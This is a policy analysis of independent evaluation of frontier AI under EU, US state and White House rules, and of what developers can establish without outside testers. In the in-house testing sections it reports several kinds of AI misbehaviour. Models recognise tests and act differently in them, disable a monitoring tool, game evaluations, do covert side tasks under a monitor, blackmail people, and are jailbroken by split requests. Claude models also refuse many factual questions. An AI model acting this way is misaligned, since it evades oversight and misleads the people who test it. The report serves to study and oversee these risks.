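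The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, as the European Commission explains. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Commission.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show this another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

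The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers of Kimi and Qwen are not on the list.

Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that hires only a biology specialist therefore still needs outside evaluators for at least three other risks.

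The evaluators must get adequate time and access. The Code suggests at least four weeks in most cases. Access includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies' own frameworks use the same phrase to preserve their discretion, but the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. This gives a developer less room to decide that its evaluators don't need a particular kind of access.

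### Who counts as independent

Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It must also know the relevant field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets.

The definition is hard to apply to some evaluators. SecureBio collects licence fees from developers, and Apollo Research hopes to sell them its monitoring tool. An evaluator can have a developer as a customer without depending on it, but the Code does not specify how much income from one company would be too much.

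The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was still working on this in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on the independence and qualifications evaluators should have. Until the Office settles the question, a developer can choose an evaluator in good faith and later learn that the Office doesn't consider it independent.

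### The exception for similar models

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the earlier model was built and what it can do, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

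The new model then has to pass three checks. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. And it must have no known differences, such as in its design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A developer could hardly use it for a model it advertises as its most capable yet. Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, though, a model that improved only at programming might need outside cyber tests but no new biology tests.

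The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references, which is a weakness because some of them had little outside testing. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or to give the newer model the full assessment, including the outside tests it skipped.

### The exception for a failed search

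The Code also excuses a developer that looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The developer must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code doesn't define "early" or specify how many evaluators a developer should approach, or whether an evaluator that would have accepted on better terms counts as unavailable.

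A developer that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code already requires a safety margin, which must reflect the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the possibility that someone will defeat the safeguards. Without an outside test, the margin has to cover more uncertainty, but the Code gives no formula for adjusting it.

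Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that completes more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its own staff get the new model to complete 42%. With earlier models, outside evaluators got results up to 10 percentage points higher than the staff did. Without an outside test, the developer should assume the true figure could be as high as 52%, which is over the limit. If its staff had measured 35%, adding the same 10 points would give 45%, and it could release the model.

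If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict its release, add protections, and repeat the assessment. The launch can therefore still be delayed even though the exception removes the need for an outside test.

The developer must also explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions for the exception, in a report normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must justify the launch and state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it doesn't have to explain why there were none, so the Office might not see that explanation until the public has been using the model for three weeks.

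A developer that can't find an evaluator must still allow outside tests after launch. Unless the exception for similar models applies, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' reasoning where available. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators have better publication rights than many pre-release testers, but any harm may already have begun by the time they test the models.

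### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and reports that one set covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, which is probably more accurate because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in these matters.

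The Commission did not name the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The AI Office is therefore asking about outside testing, but the companies' answers are not public. A company that ignores such a request or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

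If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. METR had to negotiate for such access at Anthropic, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

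The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Ties such as METR's to Anthropic and Apollo's to OpenAI don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people best able to examine a company may already work with it or a competitor.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The lack of an outside test would probably not be enough by itself, because the Code is voluntary. But it could help show that the company had not properly assessed its model's risks, which the Act requires it to do.

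The Office also needs staff to use these powers. The Code's drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they cited UK AISI as an example of how to recruit them.

### State laws in the United States

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. California and New York had already passed similar laws, but without an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as a significant step beyond both.

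The audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and yearly audits begin a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, much less than the European maximum.

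DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor must be independent and experienced, and must have access to all necessary materials. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports.

An auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and with its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, stresses that the framework's standards are the company's own. If OpenAI could find no suitable evaluator, for example, an auditor might well accept a launch without outside evaluation, because OpenAI's framework calls for it only where feasible. The audit could still reveal that a company never looked for an evaluator.

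California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new frontier model must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now follows much the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The legislature had passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying.

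The federal government could still override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, although an executive order can't repeal them. Congress could override them through the draft Great American AI Act, but it is unlikely to pass soon. The draft also proposes licensing private auditors, an idea Virginia has told its officials to study. For now, a developer has to plan for the Illinois audit, even though a court or a later Congress could remove the requirement before 2028.

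### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

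The Accord's text fits on one page. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also promises to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and to make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump also described the approach as "self-policing".

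In early December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

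The deadline for hiring auditors is tight. A public call of the length the European Code suggests, opened on the day of the announcement, would have closed on December 31, leaving no time to choose anyone. But the companies had known since September that they would need auditors, and some may extend arrangements they already have. Anthropic could propose METR, for instance, but the Accord doesn't make clear whether an evaluator with such close access to one company would qualify.

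Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also doesn't define independence, require the auditor to publish anything or give it access to models before release. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor would assess whether a company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", which it could do without measuring what a new model can do. If the auditor found a serious fault, the company's board would oversee the repair, but the Accord wouldn't prevent a launch in the meantime.

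The signatories promised to agree on standards, and the Accord allows that its measures might one day become law. This could make the Accord more useful than its wording suggests. For now, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with a very narrow assignment.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord for Anthropic, wants the government to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The law would let the government block risky training, and it might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

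David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. An established developer can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing more easily than a new competitor can. It also has relationships with METR and the other evaluators. There are too few evaluators to serve everyone, so a start-up might have to wait for a test that Anthropic could arrange quickly.

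Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the rest of the technology industry in lobbying against the Illinois law, which partly fits the suspicion of regulatory capture. But it is equally consistent with a sincere belief that audits are necessary. The law's $500 million threshold also exempts the small companies that capture would be expected to hurt, and Amodei's waiting period would most affect the developers with the strongest models, including his own company.

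The objection is a better argument for writing such a law carefully than for having no law. Legislators could exempt smaller developers, pay for more evaluators and keep the largest companies from writing the tests. They would also need to decide what happens when no evaluator is available, because a requirement without exceptions would let a shortage of evaluators block a safe model.

### An evaluator withdraws two weeks before launch

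Suppose a company that has signed the European Code is about to launch its most capable model in Europe and the United States. Ten business days before the launch, the outside evaluator due to test it for loss of control withdraws. Other outside evaluators have already tested it for the other risks.

The company can't use the exception for similar models because the new model scores higher than its predecessors. The other exception excuses a failure to appoint an evaluator, but the Code doesn't mention evaluators that accept and then withdraw. The company's case for this exception depends on what it did months earlier. If it had held a public call, considered several candidates and now quickly contacted the others, the AI Office would have good reason to treat the search as genuine. If it had approached only one evaluator, it would struggle to show "early search efforts", especially since,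 under the Code, signatories are to interpret its terms in light of its purpose.

Starting a new search would delay the European launch by six weeks, even if the two sides agreed a contract immediately. A public call of 20 business days would close 10 business days after the planned launch, and testing would take another four weeks. Using a candidate from the earlier search could save most of the time spent on the call.

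The company can keep its launch date if its earlier search for an outside evaluator was good enough and the risk of losing control of the model is still acceptable with a wider safety margin. The second condition may be hard to show if the model often recognises tests, because the company's own results would be less reliable too. The company would also have to explain to the AI Office why there was no outside test, and give outside evaluators access after the launch.

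If the search for an evaluator was not good enough, launching on time would break the company's commitment under the Code. The company would then have to persuade the AI Office that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way, and could be fined if it failed.

The American rules would not delay the launch. California would require the company to disclose how far outside evaluators had been involved. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could find a violation after the launch if the company's framework had promised an outside test without exception. The Accord does not require testing before release, and the government's review under the June order is voluntary. The company could therefore launch in the United States on the planned date and hold the model back in Europe while it looked for a replacement evaluator.

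## What can a developer establish without outside testers?

A developer that has lost its outside evaluator still has its own testers. They usually have more time with the model, more computing capacity and better access than an outsider would. But they work for the company that wants to launch the model, and they can't know whether another team would have gotten the model to do more.

### What in-house tests can show

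The developer's staff can repeat tests that outside evaluators have already designed. A result that reveals a danger is useful evidence no matter who ran the test, but the reliability of a reassuring result depends on how hard the staff tried to find problems.

Developers can also compare the new model with a predecessor that outsiders tested. They should run both models under the same conditions, because old scores may be misleading. OpenAI warned in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, since its graders, datasets and policies change over time.

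A comparison can also miss a real improvement if the test is too easy. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology exam with one right answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models its harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. A developer that relied on the easier version would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

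A company can attack its own safeguards to confirm that it has fixed a known jailbreak, but not that no jailbreaks remain. UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's long search.

Developers' clearest advantage is their ability to search logs. Anthropic found its models' break-ins this way, but it began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. A company may thus have the evidence for months before anyone thinks to look for it. Before a launch, most logs come from tests and employee use, which differ from how criminals would use a model.

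### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model disables a monitoring tool that gets in the way of a task. The developer runs 300 trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely might get through 300 trials by luck.

If the model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

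(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a developer would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 trials without a failure. But a rate of 1% would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

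If the model recognised 240 of the 300 trials as tests and behaved differently in them, those trials would reveal little about how it behaves in real use, and only the other 60 would count. The bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%, which allows almost 50,000 failures in a million uses. If the model kept recognising four trials in five, the developer would need 1,500 trials to get 300 useful ones, and if it recognised all of them, no number would be enough.

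The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the failure rate is the same throughout, and that the grader catches every failure. It also assumes that one trial's result doesn't affect or predict another's. The table gives the bound when some of these assumptions fail.

| What happened in the 300 trials, none of which showed a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
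|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1.0% | About 10,000 |
| The grader misses half of all failures | 2.0% | About 20,000 |
| The model recognised 240 trials and behaved differently in them | 4.9% | About 49,000 |
| The trials were 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and rewording never changed the outcome | 9.5% | About 95,000 |

The figure for 60 trials depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the developer knows which trials the model recognised as tests, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The second is that the 60 remaining trials were as tempting as the other 240. They may have been less tempting, because a scenario with an obvious opportunity to misbehave is probably easier to recognise as a test, and in that case even 5% would be too optimistic.

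An outside evaluator who ran the same 300 trials would get the same bound, and a developer can usually run many more trials than an evaluator with three days of access. Outsiders are valuable because they think of different scenarios and have less to gain from deciding that an ambiguous result was not a failure.

### What a company can't supply

A company can't gain classified knowledge by hiring former weapons-programme staff, because they still have to keep what they learned secret. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, so a developer that loses access to CAISI has no obvious alternative for classified testing.

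A company also cannot remove its own incentive to rate its models favorably. The Chinese developer Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software-engineering tasks it had written itself, to make sure the model had not seen them in training, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

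CAISI may also be biased, since it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor. Still, the case shows how much a company's chosen tests can differ from someone else's. Z.ai wanted high scores because it was advertising its model's abilities. A company testing for dangerous abilities would usually prefer low scores, which it can get by putting little effort into the tests.

A developer can limit this problem by setting its thresholds before the tests and keeping its testers separate from the team responsible for the launch, though both teams still report to the same executives. The grading software can also introduce bias. Companies increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that these judges may prefer models from their own developer, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety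 evaluations*. A company that grades its models with its own AI could therefore get inflated scores even if its staff are scrupulous.

The hardest gap to measure is how much of a model's capability the developer's testers failed to elicit. The developer's best score reflects only what its own staff could get from the model. They may well be better at this than outsiders because they know the model, but they can't show that without letting another capable team try. Several arrangements give a developer part of what a full outside test would provide.

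### Rival companies testing each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Each switched off some of the filters around its own models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside two Claude models. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 invented the situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, almost always with no indication of which model was being tested.

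The Anthropic team found no egregious misalignment in any of the models. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with requests such as planning a terrorist attack, often without needing a pretext.

In its half of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at keeping a secret password from users but generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy.

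The exchange helped with blind spots. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in situations that OpenAI's own staff had not concentrated on, such as ones where a model could report wrongdoing to the press, although many of the results matched what OpenAI already knew. The exchange also reduced the incentive problem, since a company has little reason to rate a competitor's model too favorably. It might do so, however, if it expects the same treatment in return.

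The exchange helped less with elicitation. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't include o3-pro, which didn't work with the software, or use tests that require a model's private reasoning. Similarly, one of OpenAI's tests gave Claude prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models, so it could have missed weaknesses that only Claude had. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

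OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange covered only released models, so it could not replace pre-release testing. It also depended on relations between competitors. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service in August 2025, the month the results came out. OpenAI's programmers had reportedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

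The companies discussed a second exchange in 2026. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described a legally binding agreement under which each company could test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. Mint reported in September that the talks were still going on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, so the evidence that the deal collapsed is weak. However, the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, also suggests that they never signed.

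Ehsan suggests two obstacles to competitors testing each other's models. A company could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper imitation, and a developer that launched a model after a competitor's written warning could face much greater legal liability if something went wrong. That liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid such tests, but everyone else has a reason to want them, because ignoring a warning would carry more legal risk.

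Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing even if the companies agreed, because the exchanges take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models.

### Reviewing the methods: gpt-oss

An outside expert who can't test a model may still be able to review how the developer tests it. METR did this in 2025 before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI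 concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of danger it calls "High".

METR (2025) examined the method while OpenAI could still change it. It read a draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. After meeting OpenAI's researchers, it made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several of the 17 recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. METR asked for more checks of ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added training examples with deliberate errors. OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations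 as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partially addressed.

The review therefore directly addressed whether OpenAI had tried hard enough, and it led the company to try harder. But its scope was narrow. METR didn't test gpt-oss itself or consider whether OpenAI should release it, and it could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI ran only two of the six additional tests METR proposed.

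The review left OpenAI in control of the conclusion. METR asked what results would make a model count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. METR therefore couldn't check whether the company had applied them fairly. METR's account of the review also needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison with an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

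A review like this needs less access than a full test, so it could be easier to arrange at short notice. OpenAI has since commissioned another. Under an agreement announced in November 2026, the evaluator Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Tests that others can rerun

A developer can also make its results easier to check by publishing its tests. Anthropic has released SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system detecting it. It has also released materials for fictional scenarios that can lead models to blackmail people or leak documents. Bowman and colleagues think that publishing tests can spread more easily than exchanges between companies, because other developers and evaluators can use published tests without negotiating.

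If a company reports its score on a public test, anyone with access to the released model can rerun the test. A company that expects this has a good reason to report honestly. But outsiders can only check the score after launch, and they may be testing a version with more safeguards than the one the company tested.

Models can also learn public tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models examined. A model that has seen a safety scenario in training may behave well in it without behaving well elsewhere. The developer can search its training data for the questions, but outsiders have to trust its report of the result.

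Outsiders can run their own tests on released models instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests. Gray Swan now publishes such results and says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. In December 2026, it measured how often models exploited flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A developer could use these comparisons to check its own measurements, but only for models already released.

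### Reporting the tests in full

Readers can judge a developer's tests better if they know how it ran them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria include which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how staff drew out the model's abilities, how human experts did on the same test, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before launch. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in its report.

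Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all predate it. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partially met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Without a full account of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

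Missing context can hide a worrying result too. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and might have matched them on the others. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the exam.

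STREAM makes weak testing easier to see, but it only covers the quality of the report, so a company could describe a poor test perfectly. The company also still chooses which tests to run, so a full report reduces the effect of its incentives without removing them.

### Testing without revealing the test or the model

Some outside tests don't happen because neither side wants to share its secrets. The evaluator's questions could be exposed if it sends them to the developer's servers, and the developer could lose control of its model's weights if it sends them out. Double-blind evaluation is meant to solve this with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

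Before uploading anything, each side asks the enclave for a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key installed at the factory, and both sides compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients both sides chose, and shuts down. Either side can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

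The nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing time.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm, using prompts that the benchmarking group MLCommons had held in reserve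 and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context.

This protection had limits. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its service also checked the fingerprint. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and the team decided that replacing it would take too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose the limits in their paper.

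The pilot also used a small model on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors working together, which the method doesn't yet support. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. A developer whose evaluator withdraws two weeks before a launch would have little time for either.

Double-blind testing deals well with leaked questions. It might also help with classified knowledge, since a government could test a model without showing the company its questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions government bodies as likely users. But the developer would learn only what the government chose to share, which might not be enough to fix a problem. The method also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, and it still needs an outside evaluator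 with good questions.

CAISI's work with OpenMined is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March to study these methods with OpenMined's software and use the findings in voluntary standards. The announcement didn't commit CAISI to testing any particular model this way, so developers can't yet rely on such testing when planning a launch.

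## What can a developer do about a release that has not been tested outside?

If a planned outside test does not happen, a developer can delay the release, find another evaluator, limit access to a few vetted users, or release the model with stronger safeguards. It can also release the model and arrange tests afterwards, or launch as planned and disclose what outside evaluators have not tested. Few public cases arose because an evaluator was unavailable, so most of the evidence comes from developers that took these steps for other reasons.

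### Waiting or finding someone else

OpenAI waited 13 days between giving GPT-5.6 to a few partners on June 26 and releasing it widely on July 9, because the US government had asked for a staggered launch. In that time, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying the company made "many changes" after its discussions with officials. Those changes could be anything from a new classifier to different wording, so it's hard to judge how much the delay improved safety.

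The drawbacks of delaying a release are easier to see. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of delay keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend networks. Two competitors, Elon Musk's AI company and Meta, released updated models in the week GPT-5.6 came out. A 13-day wait is also short, and a developer whose evaluator can't give a start date doesn't know how long it will have to hold the model back.

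Using a replacement evaluator may be quicker, but it needs time to prepare. OpenAI points out that evaluators once mostly asked models questions and judged the answers, whereas today's models use tools and work through many steps. A new evaluator with two weeks will probably do best to use a test it has already built.

Another outside evaluator may have to rely heavily on the developer. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, the model that UK AISI did not get to test before release. According to Anthropic, METR based its assessment mainly on information from the company, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate long research projects. This assessment was useful, but it did not replace UK AISI's tests of attacks on simulated networks.

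### Releasing to a few vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, and only for defensive cybersecurity, because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic says its safety framework did not require this restriction, and outside groups had tested the model, so the restriction was not a response to a missing test.

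A restricted release still helps when a test is missing, because the developer knows who its users are, can monitor what they do and can cut off their access. But vetting users mainly protects against deliberate misuse. A model can still go beyond its assigned task while working for an honest customer, and vetted customers often get a version with fewer safeguards.

Early users aren't a substitute for evaluators either. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners like these can report problems in their own work, but a bank that uses a model to repair its software has no reason to check whether the model would help someone make a toxin.

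### Releasing with stronger safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with classifiers that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. On most interfaces, its successor, Fable 5.1, passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 therefore gives users almost exactly the same cyber abilities as Opus 4.8. A developer could use the same method to withhold an untested ability while releasing the rest of the model.

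The method depends on the classifiers, which also need testing. The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, though, its testers got help from Fable 5.1 by splitting an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But outsiders found the technique. Stronger safeguards therefore compensate better for a missing capability test than for a missing test of the safeguards themselves.

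Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Releasing first and testing afterwards

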